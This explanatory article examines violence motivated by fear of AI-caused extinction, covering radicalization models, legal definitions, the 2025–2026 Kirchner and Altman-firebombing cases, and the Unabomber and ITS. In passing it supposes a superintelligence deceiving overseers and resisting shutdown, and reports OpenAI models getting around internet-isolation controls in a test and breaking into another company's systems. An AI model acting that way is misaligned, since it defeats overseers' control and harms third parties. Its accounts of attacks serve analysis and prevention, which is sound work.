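# Preventing violence motivated by the belief that AI will cause human extinction

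## What violent radicalization over AI risk means

Violent radicalization over AI risk is the process by which a person who fears that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity comes to see violence against the people building it as justified, or to take part in it. The fear is lawful and widespread, and some heads of AI companies voice it. Attacks motivated by it are rare and recent. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *War Against Technology*, by the terrorism scholar Mauro Lubrano (2026), cites reports that the suspect carried a manifesto about the existential dangers of AI.

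An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A catastrophic belief is the belief that a civilization-scale disaster is likely and near. Someone can accept that AI poses an existential risk without holding a catastrophic belief, for example if they put the danger at 2% and a century away.

### The claim that AI could cause extinction

Engineers train a modern AI system on data, reward good results, and then test it, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what people actually want. The fear of extinction starts from the fact that nobody has solved this problem for systems much more capable than today's.

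AI already helps with research on AI. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If AI takes over most of that research, each generation of systems could build a better one faster than people can follow, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. This could lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human ones might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. People could then die because they were in its way, or because it took the resources they need to survive.

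Millions of people first heard this argument in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable systems, said that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three statements. Hubinger's estimate is personal, and he rates the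 risk from current models as low. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* notes that his concern is a future superintelligence.

Other well-known estimates sound similar but measure different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, there will be a permanent loss of control, after which most people could die.

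Amodei's position is milder than the 25% suggests. Semafor reported that in a January 2026 essay he called disaster plausible but not inevitable, and warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. According to *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), Altman wrote in September that AI progress "could go very badly" in two ways. Campaigners go further. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants governments to ban training AI systems above a set threshold. He told a Chinese newspaper that monitoring AI chips internationally might be easier than monitoring nuclear weapons, in an interview that Huxiu republished in *OpenAI与Anthropic前研究员离职警告* (2026).

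Critics answer that the companies are hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them. Hype doesn't easily explain why a researcher gave up his job, though his sincerity does not make the forecast right. Some security experts instead question the extinction framing. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of another company's systems. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Hall that incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable way to address them.

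### Opinion, action, extremism and terrorism

Someone can believe all of this and never think of hurting anyone. The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, therefore distinguish two kinds of radicalization. Radicalization of opinion means coming to regard violence for a cause as justified, whether or not one acts on that view. Radicalization of action means coming to take part in such violence, with or without extreme opinions beforehand.

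McCauley and Moskalenko picture radicalization of opinion and radicalization of action as two separate pyramids, a model they still use in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026). The opinion pyramid runs from people who do not care about the cause, through sympathizers and people who justify violence for it, to those who feel a personal moral duty to commit it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through activists who stay within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and can move up one pyramid without moving up the other. The main evidence for the model is that far more people justify violence than commit it. Polls implied that about 50,000 adult Muslims in the United States, and as many in Britain, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was at least sometimes justified, while perhaps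 hundreds had acted. This ratio comes from jihadism and may not apply to AI.

Political violence is force against people, or destructive force against property, used to advance a cause. Extremism is a looser term, and governments define it differently. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* defines it as promoting or advancing an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance, with the aim of destroying other people's rights, overturning parliamentary democracy, or making it easier for others to do either. Under that guidance, simply holding a belief is never extremism. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2015 definition of violent extremists included anyone who supports or commits ideologically motivated violence. McCauley and Moskalenko object that such wording increases the number of enemies a hundredfold, because it groups people who hold an opinion with people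 who commit violence.

The legal definition of terrorism also varies by country. US federal law defines domestic terrorism as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to coerce a civilian population or to sway a government by intimidation or by means such as assassination (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *18 U.S.C. §2331*, 2009). Domestic terrorism is not itself a federal crime, so prosecutors charge the conduct under other statutes (Berris and Foster, *Domestic Terrorism*, 2021). British law also covers serious damage to property, provided that the actor means to influence a government or intimidate the public and is advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause (Crown Prosecution Service, *Terrorism*). Burning down an empty data center to frighten the public could therefore count as terrorism in Britain, but in the United States that would depend on whether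 the fire endangered anyone's life.

### Whether property damage is violence

Activists themselves disagree about whether "violence" should include attacks on property. The argument for reserving the word for attacks on people is that the distinction matters morally and English has no other single word for such attacks. The AI researcher David Krueger, who campaigns against the race to build advanced AI, accepts that point but still prefers the broader meaning, for three reasons. First, many people already use the word broadly, so a movement that destroys property will look violent however its members define the term. Second, attacks on property can escalate, because the law commonly allows owners to use proportionate force against people to defend their property. Third, such attacks can hurt people directly, because it is hard to set fire to a building without some risk to people inside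 or nearby. Krueger would not count graffiti, because he thinks violence has to involve force.

His first reason concerns reputation and would no longer hold if usage changed. The third is the strongest, though it matters a great deal for arson and hardly at all for a smashed camera. According to Krueger, the protest group Stop AI counts property damage as violence under its nonviolence policy, while PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, rejects all illegal activity.

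British courts have disagreed over a similar question. The government banned Palestine Action, a group that damages property at defense companies and on military bases, as a terrorist organization. In February 2026 the High Court held that the scale of the group's activities did not warrant a ban. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June, and Chief Justice Sue Carr said it was "not a sustainable proposition" to call the group non-violent, according to ABC News' *UK’s ban on Palestine Action was lawful, Court of Appeal says* (2026). *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that Huda Ammori, a co-founder, has vowed to continue the case in the Supreme Court. In March, Tecca (2026), of the civil liberties group Liberty, criticized the statutory definition as "one-size-fits-all" because hundreds of powers and offences depend on it.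 One can share that worry about the law and still accept Krueger's broad use of the word, as long as one always says whether the target was a person or a thing.

### Four hard cases

A hunger strike outside an AI company's office is not political violence, because it uses no force against another person and damages nothing. The striker risks their own life for a political cause, but British law expressly counts endangering a life towards terrorism only when the life is someone else's. The striker is an activist, and may well have chosen to fast because other tactics seemed wrong.

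Blocking the office door is harder to classify because it is often illegal. The action pyramid sorts by legality at that point, so it puts blockaders on the same "radical" level as people who burn down empty buildings. But legality is a poor guide to violence, since sitting in a doorway uses no force against people and destroys nothing. The UK guidance likewise says that its definition is not meant to capture protest groups that sometimes cross into disruption. A blockade would count as violent if a protester hit a guard or broke down the door.

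Supporting a ban on superintelligence, such as the one Soares proposes, does not make someone a justifier of violence or an extremist. States ultimately use force to uphold treaties and laws, so a person who wants such a ban is in some sense asking for force, but so is anyone who supports a law against burglary. If that were enough to make someone a justifier of violence, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed such a ban, would belong on the upper levels of the opinion pyramid, and the category would be useless. Under the UK guidance, advocating changes to the law by Parliament is not extremism. Which kinds of state force would be right is a separate ethical question.

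No definition can classify a joke about killing an executive from its words alone. Lubrano reports that the suspect in the attack on Altman's home had earlier called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Many people have made similar remarks and done nothing more. Such a remark may express a radical opinion, dark humor, or a threat, and under British law a threat can itself amount to terrorism if it meets the other conditions. Under the UK guidance, officials look first at intention and, where that is unclear, for a pattern, typically three or more instances within six months. Threat assessment, the case-by-case judgement of whether a particular person is moving towards violence, also relies on behavior.

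### Five motives for attacking AI targets

Someone who attacks an AI company or a data center may have motives other than fear of extinction. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) finds three recurring themes in the history of resistance to technology: a material one, in which technology threatens people's livelihoods; an ontological one, in which it is an oppressive power that cuts people off from one another and from nature; and an existential one, in which it endangers humanity's survival.

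Job loss belongs to the material dimension and is an old motive. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Luddites, skilled English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, first sought negotiation and regulation, and some turned to breaking machines after those efforts repeatedly failed. Local opposition to data centers is also mostly material, but usually concerns power bills and land use. An April 2026 shooting at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor was reportedly related to a planned data center.

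Anarchist groups have other reasons for violence. The cell that claimed an arson attack on a data center site in Meudon, France, in November 2025 accused the operator of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza. Lubrano connects such claims to the anarchist idea of a "prison-society", in which a technological elite uses machines to control everyone else. This is chiefly an ontological grievance about domination.

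Hostility to technology in general is the motive most easily confused with fear of extinction, because both fall within the existential dimension. Anti-technology extremism is the view that modern technology as a system must be destroyed, by violence if necessary. According to Lubrano, its adherents see technology as a single "megamachine", aim to defend nature or humanity against it, expect an apocalypse, and fight without leaders to hasten the collapse of industrial society. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, remains their main reference point. A person can worry about superintelligence without holding any of these views. Hubinger builds AI for a living, and people in his camp typically want to solve alignment or stop one line of research, while leaving other technology in place.

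One attacker can have several motives, and public claims of responsibility are not always candid. Still, of the incidents in Lubrano's timeline from November 2025 to April 2026, only the attack on Altman's home has a reported link to fear of extinction. The timeline covers only selected incidents, and Lubrano says no comprehensive database of such attacks exists, but treating the motives as one would overstate the danger from people worried about extinction. It would also encourage securitization, which means treating a political disagreement as a security threat to be met with surveillance and policing. Lubrano expects that this would confirm what extremists already say about the state.

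### A harm that has not happened yet

A person who attacks an AI company to prevent extinction is acting against something that has not happened and may never happen. The justification has to depend on a forecast and on the belief that lawful means have failed or will fail. Some other grievances about AI concern harm that has already happened, such as a translator's lost income or a higher electricity bill for someone living near a data center.

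The forecast is unusually hard to check. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and Axios observes that inside a lab a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear the same figure as a safety alarm. The forecast also carries unusual authority because the people under threat often agree with it. Most targets of political violence deny the harm their attackers accuse them of causing, but Hubinger and Marks have themselves said publicly that it could happen.

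The belief that lawful means have failed can change within weeks. In September 2026, a reader could have found support for it in the fact that AI companies kept working at full speed while asking for regulation. But the same week's news also gave reasons to doubt it. Sanders had proposed a ban, a briefing for senators was planned, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown.

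## Attacks and threats against AI targets in 2025 and 2026

Two people have allegedly threatened or attacked an AI company out of fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, allegedly made threats that led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in November 2025. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama of firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. The only person reportedly hurt in either case was a colleague of Kirchner's.

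Both cases came soon after analysts had started to warn of such violence. In September 2025, the risk intelligence firm RANE published *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, which described only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure such as data centers. RANE expected worse because it thought AI would feed existing extremist ideologies and create new ones.

### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

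Kirchner had studied neuroscience and worked as an electrical engineering technician before moving from Seattle to the San Francisco Bay Area. He and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI there in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI, but they wanted to break the law in protest and PauseAI did not. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, says she kicked them out, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

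Stop AI's main tactic was blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. On a Saturday in February 2025, when nobody was at work, its members chained the front doors shut and sat down in front of them. At a protest that month, Kirchner explained his reasons to a reporter, saying that nobody can prove something smarter than people will stay safe forever and that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that he called the blockade civil disobedience and invited others to join.

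San Francisco prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and a third member, Wynd Kaufmyn, with trespassing and other misdemeanors. The three admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business but wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the risk of extinction. In November 2025, their defense team had Altman served with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Up to this point, Kirchner's known offenses were nonviolent.

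That month Kirchner fell out with the group. Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds, and one of its leaders said Kirchner had punched him in a dispute about the organization. Kirchner also reportedly said he had given up on nonviolence. The group expelled him. According to KQED, Stop AI said the assault and his statements had made its members fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of companies pursuing superintelligence. Members warned OpenAI and the police.

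On November 21 Kirchner posted on social media that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Shortly before 11 a.m. police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. Fortune reports that callers that day described a threat to "murder people". OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that afternoon, and a message on its internal chat system said that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Wired first reported the lockdown, in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, without naming the man. The next day Stop AI named Kirchner in a public statement that, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, stressed the group's commitment to nonviolence.

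No attack followed. On the day of the lockdown, a judge issued a bench warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed a hearing in the trespass case. He was still missing in July 2026.

Most of the evidence that Kirchner threatened anyone comes from people who had just quarreled with him, and he has not answered it in court. Their account is still fairly credible, because they shared his cause and reporting a co-founder to the police was bound to hurt its reputation. It is less clear how much his fear of extinction contributed to the threat. He certainly had that fear, but the earlier quarrel was about money and control of a small organization.

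His co-defendants Kaufmyn and Reichstadter held the same belief but acted on it by blocking doors and going to jail. Kaufmyn, who taught computer science for more than 40 years, told reporters on the day of the lockdown that she saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" and that people who believed this had to do everything they could to stop it. Police arrested Reichstadter again two weeks later, when he returned to protest at OpenAI in apparent violation of a court order. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* quotes a Wall Street Journal article that placed Kirchner among many young people who had left careers to work against AI in think tanks, nonprofits and street protest groups.

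### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Moreno-Gama was 20 and lived in Spring, Texas, a suburb of Houston. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal history. She also says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to Newsday (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his reported call for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, though he could have said both at different times.

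*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an affidavit by an FBI agent, gives the most detailed account of what Moreno-Gama allegedly did. It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, he threw a lit firebomb at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate, and fled. According to the affidavit, he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m. and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices on him. Nobody was hurt at either place, and OpenAI's security team described the damage at the house as minimal, according to Mission Local.

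Police also found a three-part document that Moreno-Gama had apparently written. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing. The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived, telling him to take his survival as a divine sign that he should redeem himself. Villalobos adds that Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college the same day.

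If the document is authentic, it is the clearest evidence so far that fear of extinction motivated an attack. Its stated subject is extinction, and it contains a case for killing and a call for others to act. The religious language in the letter does not come from the usual argument about superintelligence, and could reflect his faith, a taste for drama, or illness. The affidavit is also one-sided, because Villalobos included only the facts needed to show probable cause. The public has seen only a few phrases of the document.

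#### The charges

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions. The state of California has brought eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home. The others include attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and possession of an incendiary device. The possible penalties range from 19 years to life in prison, according to WTOP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home set to appear* (2026). When prosecutors announced the charges, officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack.

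The federal government has brought two charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to ten. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm for the second charge, and the affidavit describes no other weapons.

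Neither federal charge is a terrorism charge. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, said that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. That may be difficult to show, because the published parts of the document contain threats against executives and investors but no demands of any government. Prosecutors could argue instead that he meant to intimidate a civilian population, which the federal definition also covers, but they would have to explain why the listed executives and investors count as one.

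The main dispute in the state case is about intent. Ward called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But attempted murder requires an intent to kill, not an injury. As evidence of intent beyond the scorched gate, prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama spent weeks preparing, drove from Texas with a gun, ammunition, a knife and a list of targets, and planned either to kill the people in the house or to force them outside and kill them there. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain* reports these claims from a bail hearing in May, and no court has tested them yet.

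#### The plea and the defense's account of psychosis

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to all state charges on May 5. Ward attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and the judge granted her request for an evaluation. At the bail hearing, she said he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis. He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and had received more than one diagnosis.

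Prosecutor Heather Trevisan objected that the defense had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Ward replied that prosecutors were not entitled to the rest until 30 days before trial. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in jail because he considered him a danger to the public. Wine said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently", and cited the violence and the long preparation.

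In July Ward said that her client had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, which gives a defendant treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution, but Ward said the defense was not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported these developments on July 8, when the federal charges were also still pending.

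Weeks of planning do not rule out psychosis, especially if Moreno-Gama had been ill since February. Even if he was psychotic, his beliefs about extinction could still have played a part, because a psychotic person can take his fears from arguments that healthy people make. But if he acted because he was psychotic, his case is poor evidence that fear of extinction leads people who are well to violence. The defense has an interest in stressing illness and the prosecution in stressing deliberation, and most of the medical evidence that might settle the matter is not public.

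### Attacks with other or unknown motives

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired at the house of Ron Gibson, a city-county councilor in Indianapolis who had supported a data center project. Thirteen bullets hit the house. Investigators reportedly found a note there reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. The note suggests a dispute over local development and doesn't mention superintelligence.

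The Indianapolis shooting was arguably the more dangerous of the two attacks because the bullets hit a family house rather than a gate. It also shows that opponents of AI infrastructure can pick targets far from Silicon Valley. Commentators often mention the two attacks together because they happened in the same week. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* does so but cautions that they do not prove a unified movement exists, and the Counter Extremism Project makes the same point. The alleged motives differ, and neither source describes any contact between the people involved.

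In Europe, anarchist cells have claimed most of the comparable attacks, including the Meudon arson and sabotage of the power supply in Germany. These groups attack AI because of what they think it already does.

Two other incidents in the United States have no established link to fear of extinction, though their targets make it easy to assume one. Someone fired a gun near Altman's home after the firebombing, and the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 on threats against Anthropic staff.

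### How many cases involve fear of extinction

The table leaves out incidents whose motive or circumstances are too uncertain to compare.

| Date | Target | Harm | Stated motive | Link to extinction beliefs | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Data center site in Meudon, France | Arson | Surveillance and the war in Gaza | None reported | Unclear |
| November 21, 2025 | OpenAI staff in San Francisco (Kirchner) | Office lockdown, no attack | None published for the alleged threat | He held the belief; its role in the alleged threat is uncertain | Warrant in the earlier trespass case; missing as of July 2026 |
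| April 6, 2026 | Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis | 13 bullets hit the house | Opposition to data centers, according to a note | None reported | Unclear |
| April 10, 2026 | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters (Moreno-Gama) | Fire on a gate, no injuries | Danger of AI to humanity, according to a document police found | Direct, if the document is authentic | Pleaded not guilty; preliminary hearing set for August 19, 2026 |

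Two of the four cases have a link to fear of extinction, and only one of those two involved an attack on an AI target. This does not mean that half of all violence against AI comes from people worried about extinction, because these are prominent cases, and a threat to OpenAI gets far more coverage than a burned cable or a smashed camera. The share also depends on which incidents count. Excluding threats would remove Kirchner's case, and the share linked to extinction would fall if the count included every act of sabotage for which an anarchist cell gave AI as one reason.

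A better count would need a comprehensive database, which Lubrano says is missing. Without one, it's impossible to say how fast such violence is growing, or whether the cluster in April 2026 was a coincidence or the start of a trend. A useful database would include threats and foiled plots as well as attacks, and separate them by motive. It would also record whether each motive comes from a claim of responsibility, the suspect's own writings, or only a prosecutor or journalist.

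Because there are so few cases, the history of other causes may be a better guide than statistics. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

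## Bombings and shootings by opponents of technology

The Luddites are a poor comparison for people who attack technology companies, though the comparison is common. The Luddites, whose campaign began in 1811, acted together over livelihoods they were already losing, and they mostly attacked machines. ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, links them to the neo-Luddites of the 1980s, who worried about nature and human relationships, and then to extremists who wanted to dismantle industrial society. Ted Kaczynski, the most famous of those extremists, attacked people, worked alone and had quit a good job.

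### Theodore Kaczynski

Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, mailed or planted 16 bombs in the United States. They killed three people and injured 23, or 24 by the FBI's count. Kaczynski studied at Harvard and became a mathematics professor at Berkeley in 1967, but he quit a few years later and settled in a cabin near Lincoln, Montana. His first bomb injured a security guard at Northwestern University in May 1978, according to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013).

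More than 150 investigators and other staff eventually worked on the case full time. They examined bomb fragments and victims' lives in minute detail but could not identify the bomber. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) gives two reasons: he took care to leave no forensic evidence, and he picked his victims at random from library research.

Kaczynski chose his targets only partly at random. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, the political theorist Fleming (2024) examined the journals, drafts and letters that agents took from Kaczynski's cabin, and points out that he targeted scientists and corporate executives, not government officials or people he had personal grudges against. He chose these categories for what they represented, but the individuals within them were interchangeable. A researcher could become a target because of his field, without ever having met Kaczynski or heard of him.

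The bombs also endangered people Kaczynski was not targeting. John Zerzan, an anarchist writer who became one of Kaczynski's closest confidants, objected in 1995 that bombs sent by mail could easily kill children or mail carriers.

#### The argument of the manifesto

Kaczynski explained himself in "Industrial Society and Its Future", a 35,000-word essay. It starts from the claim that people need goals that take effort and need to reach them reasonably often, which he called the power process. He argued that getting food, water and shelter used to satisfy this need, but industry has made survival easy. People therefore turn to "surrogate activities" such as sports, hobbies, research and activism, which he thought were not enough.

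He added that large organizations cannot function unless people suppress anger, violence and favoritism towards their relatives. He called people who absorb such norms too deeply "oversocialized" and said they feel powerless. He blamed all this for the depression, anxiety and addiction he saw around him.

The politics come from another premise, that technology is one interlocking system of machines and techniques. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* summarizes the belief that this system perpetuates itself and traps even the people nominally in charge. On this view, reforming one part is useless. Kaczynski wanted a small, committed core to lead a revolution against the whole system, and he rejected any competing goal.

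Fleming traces these ideas to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and to popular science writers, and finds almost nothing in them from environmentalism except the ideal of "wild nature". Many peaceful people would accept some of the diagnosis, but the remedy doesn't follow from it. Someone who finds modern work empty can look for different work or campaign for shorter hours. Kaczynski needed the premise that technology is a single system to rule out such answers. That premise is the least plausible part of the essay, since societies have often restricted one technology while keeping others.

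#### The decision to publish

In 1995 Kaczynski sent the essay to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. Officials argued over whether printing it would mean "giving in to terrorists". The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and the attorney general, Janet Reno, approved publication, hoping a reader would recognize the author. The newspapers published it jointly in September.

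Thousands of people sent in names of possible suspects. Kaczynski's estranged brother David read the manifesto, and David's wife pointed out how closely it resembled an essay Ted had written in 1971. Both texts contained the phrase "sphere of human freedom". A&E's *Thirty Years Ago, Unabomber Ted Kaczynski Published the Manifesto* reports that the couple had a private investigator and a former FBI behavioral expert examine the similarity before they went to the authorities.

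Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* says that David Kaczynski anguished for months. More people might die if he kept quiet, but his brother Ted could face execution if he reported his suspicion and was right. In BBC's *The Unabomber's ego may have led to his downfall* (2026), David described wondering what it would be like to live "with my brother's blood on my hands". He approached the FBI through a lawyer, and Ted became suspect number 2,416.

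Agents compared the manifesto with documents David gave them, checked it against what they knew of Ted's life, and obtained a search warrant. They arrested him at the cabin on April 3, 1996. Inside they found a live bomb ready for mailing and 40,000 pages of journals, some of which described his crimes. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and died in 2023.

Publishing Ted Kaczynski's essay was probably the right decision. Seventeen years of forensic work had failed to identify him, and the bomb found in his cabin suggests that he planned more attacks. But publication led to his arrest only because his brother had old family papers to compare with the essay and the courage to come forward. It also gave a murderer a national audience, and the essay is now available in more than a dozen languages.

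Governments are unlikely to face the same choice again, because an attacker today can post a manifesto online or, as the FBI alleges Daniel Moreno-Gama did, email it to acquaintances. Attackers don't need to kill to get an essay published, and it can appear without an editor spending three months deciding whether to print it.

#### Isolation and mental health

Kaczynski lived as a recluse but looked for like-minded people. In the 1970s he corresponded with the environmental group Friends of the Earth because, he wrote in his journal, he might meet someone there who shared his views on technology. Later he wrote an essay urging Earth First!, a group known for sabotaging logging, to focus less on wilderness and more on opposing computers and genetic engineering. He eventually gave up on converting environmentalists. His isolation was partly political, since he could not find a movement that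 shared his goals.

Kaczynski's lawyers argued, over his vehement objections, that serious mental illness had caused the bombings. A psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia and interpreted his beliefs about technology as paranoia. Prosecutors countered that he was sane, cruel and out for revenge, quoting a 1971 journal entry in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge". Fleming read the rest of the entry and found that Kaczynski wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what it was doing to freedom, so his personal motive was also political.

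Two outside scholars also doubted the diagnosis of schizophrenia. The legal scholar Michael Mello, who corresponded with Kaczynski at length, called the evidence for it "surprisingly flimsy". The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the manifesto too clear and careful to be a madman's work. Neither was a clinician, and a person can write lucidly while holding delusions. There is less dispute that Kaczynski sought treatment for depression, anxiety and insomnia several times between 1988 and 1993.

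As a Harvard undergraduate, Kaczynski took part in an experiment, run between 1959 and 1962, in which students endured months of verbal abuse, often without knowing what the study was about. In BackStory's *Segment from Man vs. the Machine*, the historian Steven Jones suggests that the experiment may have shaped Kaczynski's later rhetoric. Other students went through the same treatment and did not become bombers, so it can be at most part of the explanation for his attacks.

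Fleming thinks psychology may explain why Kaczynski became violent but cannot explain whom he attacked. Psychology also cannot explain Moreno-Gama's alleged list of targets, whatever the court decides about his health.

### Individualists Tending to the Wild

Kaczynski's most direct imitators appeared in Mexico in 2011. Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS) sent bombs to nanotechnology researchers and credited him as an inspiration. Physics Today's *Nanotechnologists are targets of Unabomber copycat* (2011) reported that it was unclear whether ITS was a group or one person posing as one.

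*Armed Resistance* (Phillips 2012), a feature in the journal *Nature*, gives the fullest account of that year. In April a bomb meant for the head of engineering and nanotechnology at a university in Tultitlán wounded a security guard instead. In August a parcel bomb arrived for Armando Herrera Corral, who ran the technology-transfer center at the Monterrey Institute of Technology's campus in Mexico City. A colleague, the robotics researcher Alejandro Aceves López, opened it for him. The explosion pierced Aceves's lung and left a piece of shrapnel near his heart that surgeons could not remove. Herrera had burns and a burst eardrum. Most of the explosive failed to go off, and police said the full charge could have destroyed the building.

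According to Gizmodo's *Terrorists attack nanotechnology labs with bombs*, ITS wrote that it wanted to stop "gray goo", a scenario in which self-replicating nanorobots destroy the world. The idea came from a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. Like a rogue superintelligence, gray goo would be a human invention that copied itself and escaped control. But ITS also complained of nanoparticle pollution and blamed technology and civilization as a whole for any environmental catastrophe, so proof that gray goo was impossible would not have satisfied it.

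#### The effect on research and on peaceful critics

The attacks frightened people and changed some careers; Herrera, for example, left his post. At least ten campuses received bomb threats, and universities brought in sniffer dogs, identity checks and evacuation drills. Yet every researcher Phillips interviewed in Mexico said the attacks would not stop their work. Enrollment in the country's nanotechnology programs rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012, according to Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated one of the university departments. Enrollment might have grown faster without the bombs, but this one-year rise gives no sign that they deterred students.

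The attacks did hurt the lawful opposition. The ETC Group, a small Canadian nonprofit, wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. It argued that there were too few toxicology studies and that regulation was too weak, and it warned about gray goo. It had no links to ITS and publicly condemned the violence, but some Mexican scientists still accused it of stoking fear. Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a biotechnologist who often debated ETC in public and whose laboratory had been set on fire, did not blame it for the attacks but worried that extremists would use its arguments.

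Silvia Ribeiro, ETC's Latin America director, called the bombings a "sick development" that was helping the technology she opposed. She said the public question had become "Do you want nanotech or the bomb?"

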